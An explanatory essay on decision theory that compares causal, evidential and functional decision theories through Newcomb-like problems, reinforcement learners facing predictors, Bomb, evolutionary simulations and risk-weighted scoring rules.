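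Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer extended both pairings to decision problems with imperfect recall. When the time comes to act, the best advance plan is still acceptable to a causal agent with suitably generalised thirder credences and to an evidential agent with suitably generalised halfer credences. But an agent who reconsiders one situation at a time may also find a worse plan acceptable. In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, an agent makes a choice, forgets it, and chooses again. If she expects to follow the worse of two matching pairs of choices, she gains nothing by changing only one choice.

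### What a learner does in repeated Newcomb problems

The driver and Beauty know how their problems work. An agent in *reinforcement learning* has to learn from the rewards it receives. A simple learner of this kind keeps a table with an estimated value for each act in each state:

State × Act → Number

It usually takes the act with the highest value, occasionally tries another, and adjusts the table after each reward.

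If such a learner plays Newcomb's problem many times against a predictor who foresees each act with 99% accuracy, including the acts the learner tries at random, its winnings average $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. These averages match EDT's expected values, so the learner learns to take one box without any theory of evidence. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) describes an early experiment in which standard learners facing versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma learned to take the act with the highest expected payoff.

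The learner's experience is different if the predictor reads its policy but can't foresee its random draws. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, think this is more realistic for AI systems, because someone with a program's source code could work out its probabilities without knowing the result of each draw. In their version, the probability that the opaque box holds 10 equals the learner's probability of taking only that box, and the other box holds 5.

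- One box: 10p on average
- Both boxes: 10p + 5 on average

The policy as a whole earns p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p. Always taking one box is the best policy and earns 10. But for any fixed p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. The learner's random trials work like the randomised experiment that CDT calls for, so they yield the figures a causal theorist would use.

### Ratifiable policies

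Bell and colleagues define a *Newcomblike decision process*, in which the next state and the reward can depend directly on the agent's policy:

- next state: State × Act × Policy → ΔState
- reward: State × Act × State × Policy → ΔNumber

The second "State" in the reward function is the state that follows the act. The standard model of reinforcement learning has the same two functions, but without the policy as an input. The learner's table doesn't include the policy either, so it can't record what reward the learner would get under a different policy.

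Their main theorem limits which policies such a learner can converge to. Suppose the learner tries every act infinitely often, its estimates become accurate if its policy converges, and it takes inferior acts less and less often. If its policy does converge, the limit must be *strongly ratifiable*, meaning that every act the limit policy sometimes takes has the highest expected value, given that the agent follows that policy. The idea comes from a school of philosophical decision theory that calls a decision rational only if the agent would still approve of the act after learning that she had decided on it.

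Two further problems show how ratifiable policies compare with the best ones. In Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced, Death predicts whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and goes to the city he predicted to meet her. She gets 10 if she avoids him and 0 otherwise. In the coordination game, the agent plays against someone who draws an action from the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and 0 if their choices differ.

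| | Best policy | Strongly ratifiable policies |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | always one box | always both boxes |
| Death in Damascus | each city with probability 1/2 | each city with probability 1/2 |
| Coordination game | always *a* | always *a*; always *b*; *a* with probability 1/3 |

In a symmetric game against someone with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, if the twins share a policy but sample their actions from it independently, the only ratifiable policy is to defect.

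The driver's best plan passes much the same test that one-boxing fails. The encyclopedia-style entry *Absent minded driver dilemma* notes that her problem has no outside predictor, so any trouble she meets is of her own making. Her plan affects her payoff only through what she does at the junctions, so the effects of her separate choices add up to the plan's whole effect. In Newcomb's problem, the policy also affects the prediction, and the values of the separate acts don't include that effect.

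If the learner explores only finitely often, Bell and colleagues prove the weaker result that all the acts it continues to take must have equal value under its policy. An act it has stopped trying might be better. Every deterministic policy, including one-boxing, meets this condition, so a learner that stops exploring early enough can keep one-boxing.

### Learners that never settle

A learner may also fail to converge. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy exists when small changes in the policy lead only to small changes in rewards and transitions, but some learners can't reach it. An *epsilon-greedy* learner takes the act with the highest estimated value except for occasional random trials, so it can't choose Damascus and Aleppo with equal probability. Death is nearly always waiting in the city the learner rates higher. The learner's estimate for that city falls until the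 other city is rated higher, and then Death goes there instead.

A *softmax* learner can mix acts. It takes acts more often the higher it values them, and becomes more selective over time. In a version of Death in Damascus where meeting Death in Aleppo still has a payoff of 5, the best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. In simulations, softmax learners reliably found this policy if they became selective slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts whose only ratifiable policy is an even mix, and where the learner's updates push it away from that mix whenever it gets close. They proved that its policy almost surely never converges.

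They also studied the share of time a learner spends on each act, which can settle down even if the policy doesn't. If a learner ends up almost always taking its current favourite act, then every act that keeps a lasting share of its time must give the same reward as the others would if it always took that act. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the reward is 10 for always taking one box and 5 for always taking both, so such a learner can't divide its time between them in fixed shares.

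The theorem doesn't imply that every epsilon-greedy learner ends up two-boxing. Suppose the learner starts out taking one box, values each act at its average past reward, and explores less and less. When it first tries both boxes, it gets 15, so it now prefers taking both. The predictor reads the new policy and leaves the opaque box empty, so the next two rounds pay 5 each. The average for taking both boxes falls to (15 + 5 + 5) / 3, or about 8.3, and the learner returns to one box, which it still values at about 10. As such episodes become rarer, it takes one box almost all the time, although its policy never converges. If it had started out taking both boxes, its trials of one box would nearly always have paid nothing, and it would have stayed with both.

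### Giving values to policies

One remedy is to change the type of the table. Bell and colleagues mention research on learning the expected payoff of a whole policy:

Policy → Number

A learner that does this avoids the problem in principle, because it compares its earnings from one-boxing with those from two-boxing. The paper leaves open how practical this is.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that scores policies. It follows infra-Bayesianism, so it can rate a policy by its worst expected result across several hypotheses. In their Newcomb test, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing and the transparent one holds $1. A predictor with accuracy c reads the agent's probability p of taking one box and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2c − 1) + (1 − c). The policy earns

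10 × [p(2c − 1) + (1 − c)] + (1 − p)

This rises with p when 20c − 11 is positive, so one-boxing is best if c is above 0.55 and two-boxing if it is below. The agent chose the better policy in each case.

Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the experiment didn't test learning. Because nothing was unknown, the worst-case rule had no effect, and any agent that maximised expected payoff over the same policies would have made the same choices. Aryal and colleagues say their agent, unlike an EDT agent, takes one box for the correct reason, but both take one box here, so the experiment can't show that difference in reasons.

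In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) let the environment simulate the agent, so rewards can depend on what the agent would do in situations it never meets. They suggest measuring how well an agent reflects on itself by its average performance across many such environments.

The source of the rewards can also matter. Oesterheld studies an agent that tries to maximise a score from an overseer, who calculates the expected utility of each act the agent chooses. The agent has a decision theory for choosing acts, and the overseer has one for scoring them. The situation determines which of the two describes the agent's behaviour.

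### Predictors that read past acts

A predictor who has no access to the player's policy might look at her record instead. Suppose he fills the opaque box if she took one box in the previous round and leaves it empty otherwise. Taking one box now costs her $1,000 and puts $1,000,000 in the box next round. If she values a dollar next round at γ dollars now, she should take one box whenever γ is above 0.001. A CDT agent would do the same, because her choice in this round causes the prediction in the next. In a round she knows is the last, a CDT agent takes both boxes.

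This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem if the learner's state includes its previous act. The learner can then learn that taking both boxes leads to a state with an empty box. Without the previous act in its state, its table has only one entry for each choice, so it cannot record that one choice leads to better rounds than the other. Taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more in the current round, so the learner comes to prefer it.

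A predictor that reads the policy doesn't respond to single acts in this way. If a learner that nearly always takes one box happens to take both in one round, it gains $1,000 and loses nothing, because its policy and the next prediction stay the same.

Self-driving cars fall in between. Bell and colleagues imagine a test in which a car chooses each day at random between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which to expect. Careful driving may do well in such a test. But after a company has put many careful cars on the road, other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start to cut them off. They learn this partly by reading about the cars and partly from encounters with others that run the same software. A car that gives way today can therefore slow journeys for the rest of the fleet, and a learner rewarded only for its own trips won't account for that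 delay.

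## Can theories with different inputs be compared?

The easiest way to compare two learners is to let both play the same problem many times and see which gets more reward. Yudkowsky and Soares want to compare decision theories similarly, by how much utility their followers tend to get. But FDT and CDT agents have different world-models and disagree about what is doing the choosing, so it isn't obvious that they ever face the same problem.

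### The argument from winnings

One-boxers win far more money on average in Newcomb's problem, so they commonly ask two-boxers, "If you're so rational, why aren't you rich?"

Two-boxers answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Before choosing, most one-boxers have $1,001,000 in front of them, of which they leave $1,000 behind. Most two-boxers have only $1,000 in front of them, and they take all of it. On this view, two-boxers end up poorer because the predictor gave them less to choose from. Gibbard, Harper and Lewis all defended CDT along these lines.

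Yudkowsky and Soares accept that somebody could rig a problem against any theory. A mind reader might give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT, but this wouldn't show that EDT is a good decision theory. They therefore compare theories only on *fair* problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem, including how she would behave in situations that don't arise. By this definition Newcomb's problem is fair, because the predictor doesn't care why a player takes one box. It would be unfair if the predictor scanned players' brains and punished the ones who followed CDT.

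Yudkowsky and Soares haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival, but they have no proof that none exists, and they admit that their definition of fairness needs work. Suppose somebody keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes everyone who acts as the copy does. The punisher looks only at what people do, yet an FDT agent always loses this game and a CDT agent may win it. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to test the CDT agent against a copy of a CDT agent, but they know of no general way to translate such problems from one theory to another.

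Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that "depends" can mean several things. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the player's winnings also depend on what is already in the opaque box, which she can't control. An evidential theorist can take "depends" to mean evidential dependence, and on that reading EDT often does better than FDT. So we need a supposition rule to decide which problems are fair, and the theories disagree about which rule to use.

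### Whose winnings count?

Even when everyone accepts a problem as fair, they can take the average in more than one way. In a case from Soares and Fallenstein, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, which would cost the agent $1,000,000. Once started, the program stops only if the agent pays $1,000. Publication would hurt the blackmailer too, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she always recognises agents who would pay, but wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse.

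| | Average loss for all such agents | Loss for those who receive the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Agents who pay | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Agents who refuse | $900 | $1,000,000 |

An FDT agent refuses even after receiving the threat, because refusing costs her $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. If the error rate were 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and she would pay.

Schwarz points out that an agent who faces this choice does far better by following CDT. He thinks a fairer test would compare the theories' results across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them. On that test, selfish CDT agents usually win. He admits that he can't prove his test is the right one. The two columns of the table measure different things, and neither side disputes the numbers.

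Schwarz also describes a case in which he thinks FDT does worse than CDT on any reasonable measure. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born, so FDT tells him to have them. If a man with the same father followed CDT, he would not have children and his life would be better.

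A commenter replied that if every ancestor had reasoned this way, we could never explain why the first of them had children. Schwarz answered that the match between father and son only has to be likely. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply instead that the problem isn't fair by their definition, because the same behaviour leads to different results depending on which theory the son follows. A CDT follower who stays childless still exists, while an FDT follower who stayed childless probably wouldn't.

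### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known case against FDT also involves an agent who can see how things have turned out. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in Left because he predicted that she would take Right. If he had predicted that she would take Left, he would not have put a bomb in it. He makes one mistake in every trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions.

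If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, as in Parfit's hitchhiker, the costs are:

| Policy on seeing a bomb | Average cost in advance | Cost once she sees the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | $1,000,000 / 10²⁴ | $1,000,000 |
| Take Right | about $100 | $100 |

FDT recommends Left, because an agent who would take Left almost never finds a bomb there. It would still recommend Left if death were a billion times worse. CDT and EDT recommend Right, since the agent can see that Left will kill her.

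Defenders of FDT reply that a policy of taking Left saves $100 in practically every case, and that MacAskill describes the one case in a trillion trillion where it goes wrong. That explains why the policy is good to adopt in advance, but his objection is about what the agent should do once she knows she is in the exceptional case.

Another reply, familiar from counterfactual mugging, is that the agent might be the predictor's simulation, and taking Left would then keep the real box empty. This reply works only if the predictor uses simulation, as he does in MacAskill's version. One defender similarly claims that an agent's decision in a blackmail case settles whether she is real or hypothetical. Schwarz responds that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could change that.

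The error rate may also distort our intuitions. Nobody could have good evidence that a predictor was so reliable, and someone who saw the bomb would have more reason to doubt the story than to believe it. For more realistic predictors, FDT gives the ordinary answer. If death counts as a loss of $1,000,000, FDT recommends Right when the predictor is wrong more than about once in 10,000 predictions. This makes the case less relevant to practical choices, but FDT still recommends Left in the case MacAskill describes.

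### The two-box offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer devised a case that is as awkward for CDT. A seller offers a buyer two boxes for $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer has no source of randomness that she can't predict.

She can't have predicted that he would buy both boxes, so at least one contains $3. His probabilities for the two boxes containing money must therefore add up to at least 1, and he must give at least one box a probability of 1/2 or more. Since he can't affect what is inside, CDT values buying that box at

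½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more

So he buys it. But there is a 75% chance that the seller foresaw this and left the box empty, which makes his average result

¼ × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

An EDT agent buys nothing, and so does an FDT agent who thinks that the seller's prediction depends on his decision function.

A causal theorist can reply that buying is reasonable because at least one box is worth more than its price. Some versions of CDT also require the buyer to keep revising his beliefs as he deliberates. If he is about to buy the first box, he should think that it is probably empty and the second is probably full, and so switch. When he is equally likely to buy either box, each seems worth $0.50, so he still buys one.

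A causal theorist also can't easily blame the loss on a worse set of options, as he can in Newcomb's problem, because every buyer can walk away and lose nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer make the difficulty clearer by adding a second stage. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer expects to lose $0.25 on Tuesday, so he pays and loses $0.20 for certain, although he could have refused both offers. The causal theorist can reply that on Monday the buyer doesn't control what he will do on Tuesday, so paying is the best he can do. The theorist must then accept that a rational agent may pay to stop himself from making a rational choice.

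Yudkowsky and Soares describe a more extreme example based on Death in Damascus. Suppose that Death perfectly predicts where the agent will go, and that the agent values survival at $1,000,000. For $1, she can buy a truly random coin that even Death can't predict. If she flips it to choose a city, she has a 50% chance of surviving, and otherwise she has none. A CDT agent doesn't buy the coin, even though she believes that she will die. She treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so one of the cities seems to offer her at least a 50% chance without the coin.

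FDT recommends a fatal choice because it gives weight to cases the agent knows didn't happen. CDT recommends a losing purchase because it ignores a correlation the buyer believes exists. Neither result refutes the theory for someone who accepts the rule behind it.

### Are FDT and CDT rivals?

One contributor to the forum LessWrong argues that comparing the winnings of FDT and CDT agents is a mistake. A decision problem includes an agent, so if CDT treats the agent as a body and FDT treats it as an algorithm, the two theories apply to different problems, even if the story is the same. The writer compares them to two utilitarian theories that both value only pleasure but differ on which beings count as conscious. Those theories would recommend different acts, but this wouldn't reveal any disagreement about ethics.

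The writer invents "genetic decision theory", which counts everyone with the same genes as a single agent, to show that winnings can't settle what an agent is. In a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins, this theory considers only the outcomes where both cooperate or both defect, so it recommends cooperating. Two followers of the theory would each win $1,000,000, while two followers of CDT would each win $1,000. The larger winnings are no reason to believe identical twins are one agent. The writer concludes that we should first choose the most accurate view of agents, and only then compare decision theories that share it.

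A commenter pointed out that a genetic decision theorist would cooperate with a twin who followed another theory and defected, so her losses would show that her view was wrong. The writer agreed that the view is bad, but said the problem is its false prediction that twins always act alike.

Accuracy rules out the genetic view, but it is hard to see how it could decide between FDT and CDT. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, FDT and CDT followers can agree that exact copies always act alike. MacDermott and colleagues' two graphs differ only in what would happen if one twin did something it won't do, which no observation of the twins can test.

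The argument does support changing one feature of a theory at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT does better than EDT in the smoking lesion problem, but this comparison changes both the supposition rule and the view of the agent. An evidential agent who takes the algorithmic view might also smoke, because the link between smoking and cancer comes from people who didn't use her decision procedure. If so, part of FDT's success comes from the algorithmic view.

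Schwarz also doubts that FDT and CDT share a formula. In CDT, when we suppose that the agent does something, she does it in every case we imagine. In FDT, we might suppose instead that the decision procedure outputs "refuse" on receiving a threat. The threat then probably never comes, so in most of the imagined cases she doesn't refuse anything. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's representation theorem covers FDT, but the theorem assumes that an act is certain once we suppose that the agent does it.

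It also assumes that the agent's probabilities remain coherent. They become incoherent if she supposes that a mathematical function has a different output while remaining certain of the arithmetic that fixes its real output. Schwarz asks why FDT doesn't instead have her suppose that she is the kind of agent who would refuse, which is at least possible.

### Criterion, procedure and commitment

MacAskill's distinction between a criterion and a procedure seems to offer a way to reconcile FDT and CDT. A causal theorist can agree that, if the predictor in Bomb has not yet examined the agent, an engineer should build it to take Left. The theorist can still say that once the agent sees the bomb, the only rational choice is Right. FDT would then be a good design, and CDT would be the correct criterion.

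Schwarz agrees that the engineer's question is legitimate but would answer it differently, by building a CDT agent that cares about others. If each twin values the other's money as much as her own, cooperating is worth $999,000 more to her whatever the other twin does. An agent with enough pride would refuse to pay a blackmailer, so blackmailers who can predict this would rarely threaten her. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks situations like it almost never occur.

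Even with this distinction, the question "which procedure is best?" has no neutral answer either, because an engineer also needs a supposition rule. If the predictor has already made her prediction from the engineer's plans, a causal engineer will think the prediction is fixed and build a machine that takes both boxes, while a functional engineer will build one that takes one box.

Another way to reconcile the two sides is to read FDT as a theory of commitment, separate from decision theory. On this reading, people should make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. In Bomb, someone who had made this commitment would take Left out of loyalty to it, while wishing she didn't have to.

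This explains why a sensible person might end up acting as FDT recommends, but it applies only to people who can make such a commitment and keep it when their lives are at stake. Whether people can do that is a question for psychology. If an agent faces the bomb before making any commitment, this explanation gives them no reason to act this way.

### An evolutionary test

To find out which design does best, we could put different designs in the same environment and count their winnings. Topper (2020) did this with a computer simulation in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*. High earners were more likely to reproduce, and low earners were more likely to die. In each generation, 1% of the agents reproduced, 1% died, and another 0.1% changed to a random type.

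The prisoner's dilemma had 10,000 agents of three types in equal numbers: Defectors, who stood for CDT agents, Cooperators and FDT agents. Mutual cooperation gave each player 7 and mutual defection gave each 4, while a lone defector got 10 and the other player got 1. Before choosing, each agent received a signal that identified its opponent's type with 90% accuracy. FDT agents cooperated if the signal identified the opponent as FDT and defected otherwise. In the first generation, the expected payoff per game was 6.8 for FDT agents, 6.1 for Defectors and 3.1 for Cooperators.

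FDT agents eventually took over when the signal was at least about 65% accurate. At 60% or below, they always defected and did no better than the Defectors. FDT agents also took over when the Defectors started with a large majority, but only with mutation. Without it, the ratio of Defectors to FDT agents stayed at about nine to one. While FDT agents were rare, they didn't cooperate with each other, so they had no advantage. Random mutation apparently raised their numbers until cooperation became advantageous.

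Topper also ran transparent Newcomb with boxes worth 10,000 and 1,000 and a 99% accurate predictor. FDT agents earned 9,910 on average and CDT agents 1,100, so FDT spread quickly. When he randomized the payoffs and accuracy, FDT took over in three of six runs.

In the last game, everyone guessed a number from 0 to 100, aiming for two-thirds of the average guess. One-third of the agents guessed at random. In the first round, FDT agents guessed 21.05, which was exactly right. CDT agents guessed 23.68, which was too high because Topper had them ignore other CDT agents when estimating the average. He admits this was a shallow way to model them. If they had predicted each other correctly, both types would have guessed 20 and done equally well. One agent hardly affects the average of 10,000 guesses, so this game tests forecasting more than supposition rules.

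In the other two games, FDT agents would behave like CDT agents if nobody could read anybody else. The simulation measures success by average winnings across a population, a measure Schwarz rejects. It confirms that FDT spreads when others can read an agent's decision procedure and respond to it, as the formulas predict, but it can't show which choice is rational for someone looking at two full boxes. It also contains no EDT agents, so it doesn't support FDT over EDT.

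### A map with more than one scoring rule

All the comparisons so far rank options by expected utility. A map of decision theories that appeared on LessWrong in July 2026 makes this a separate choice. It divides a theory into three main parts:

- a supposition rule, World-model × Policy → Prospect
- a scoring rule, Prospect → Number
- a rule for how choices at different times fit together

A *prospect* is what the agent should expect if she adopts a policy, usually a probability distribution over outcomes. Expected utility is one way to score it. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed another, *risk-weighted expected utility*, which lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. For a prospect with two outcomes, where the better one has probability p, the score is

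worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious. In Newcomb's problem, the choice depends mostly on the supposition rule. A cautious agent who uses FDT's rule values taking one box at $980,100 and taking both at $1,100, so she takes one. An agent who uses CDT's rule takes both boxes for any r, because that pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains.

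In counterfactual mugging, which theory scores higher can depend on the scoring rule. The table shows how large the prize on tails must be before an updateless agent will pay $100 on heads.

| Scoring rule | Pays if the prize is more than |
|---|---|
| Expected money | $100 |
| Expected logarithm of wealth, starting with $1,000 | $111.11 |
| Risk-weighted, with r(p) = p² | $300 |

If the prize is $250, the risk-weighted agent refuses and the other two pay, although all three are updateless and agree on what each policy would lead to.

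### Which combinations are coherent?

The later parts of the map collect results about which scoring rules work with which ways of relating earlier and later choices. Suppose a coin toss gives a cautious agent $100 on heads. On tails, she can choose between $70 for certain and an 80% chance of $100. With r(p) = p², she scores the options as follows:

| | Before the toss | After tails |
|---|---|---|
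| Take $70 on tails | 77.5 | 70 |
| Gamble on tails | 81 | 64 |

She plans to gamble, but after tails she prefers the $70. Before the toss, she would pay up to $3.50 to bind herself to gamble, or to avoid seeing how the coin landed before she chooses. An agent who maximised expected money would prefer to gamble both times.

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond proved that, under some technical conditions, an agent must rank her options by expected utility if she always treats the same remaining choice in the same way, however she came to face it. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson showed that if an agent violates expected utility and chooses afresh at each stage, someone can exploit her with a series of trades that leaves her worse off whatever happens. The map's author claims that an agent who violates expected utility can avoid such a loss without changing her scoring rule if she foresees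 all the offers, picks a complete plan and carries it out. This claim is less secure than the published results, because its proof is in a technical appendix that the author describes as unverified and partly AI-generated. A risk-weighted agent who keeps to her plan must also sometimes do what she no longer prefers, as FDT agents do in Bomb.

The supposition rule also affects whether free information can hurt. According to a 2024 result by Nielsen, an expected utility maximiser never has reason to avoid free information if she supposes acts in one particular causal way and learns by conditioning. With other combinations of supposition and learning rules, she may sometimes have reason to avoid it, as when an EDT agent pays not to see the boxes in transparent Newcomb.

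The author concludes that we can't call a scoring rule coherent or incoherent without saying what it is combined with. The same applies to comparing theories, since an agent's choices in a single problem rarely reveal which part of her theory led to them. Following the map, we could instead use a series of problems that each change one thing. Changing the probabilities but not the outcomes tests the scoring rule. Adding a copy or a predictor tests the supposition rule. Changing when the agent learns something, or whether she can commit herself beforehand, tests how she relates earlier choices to later ones.
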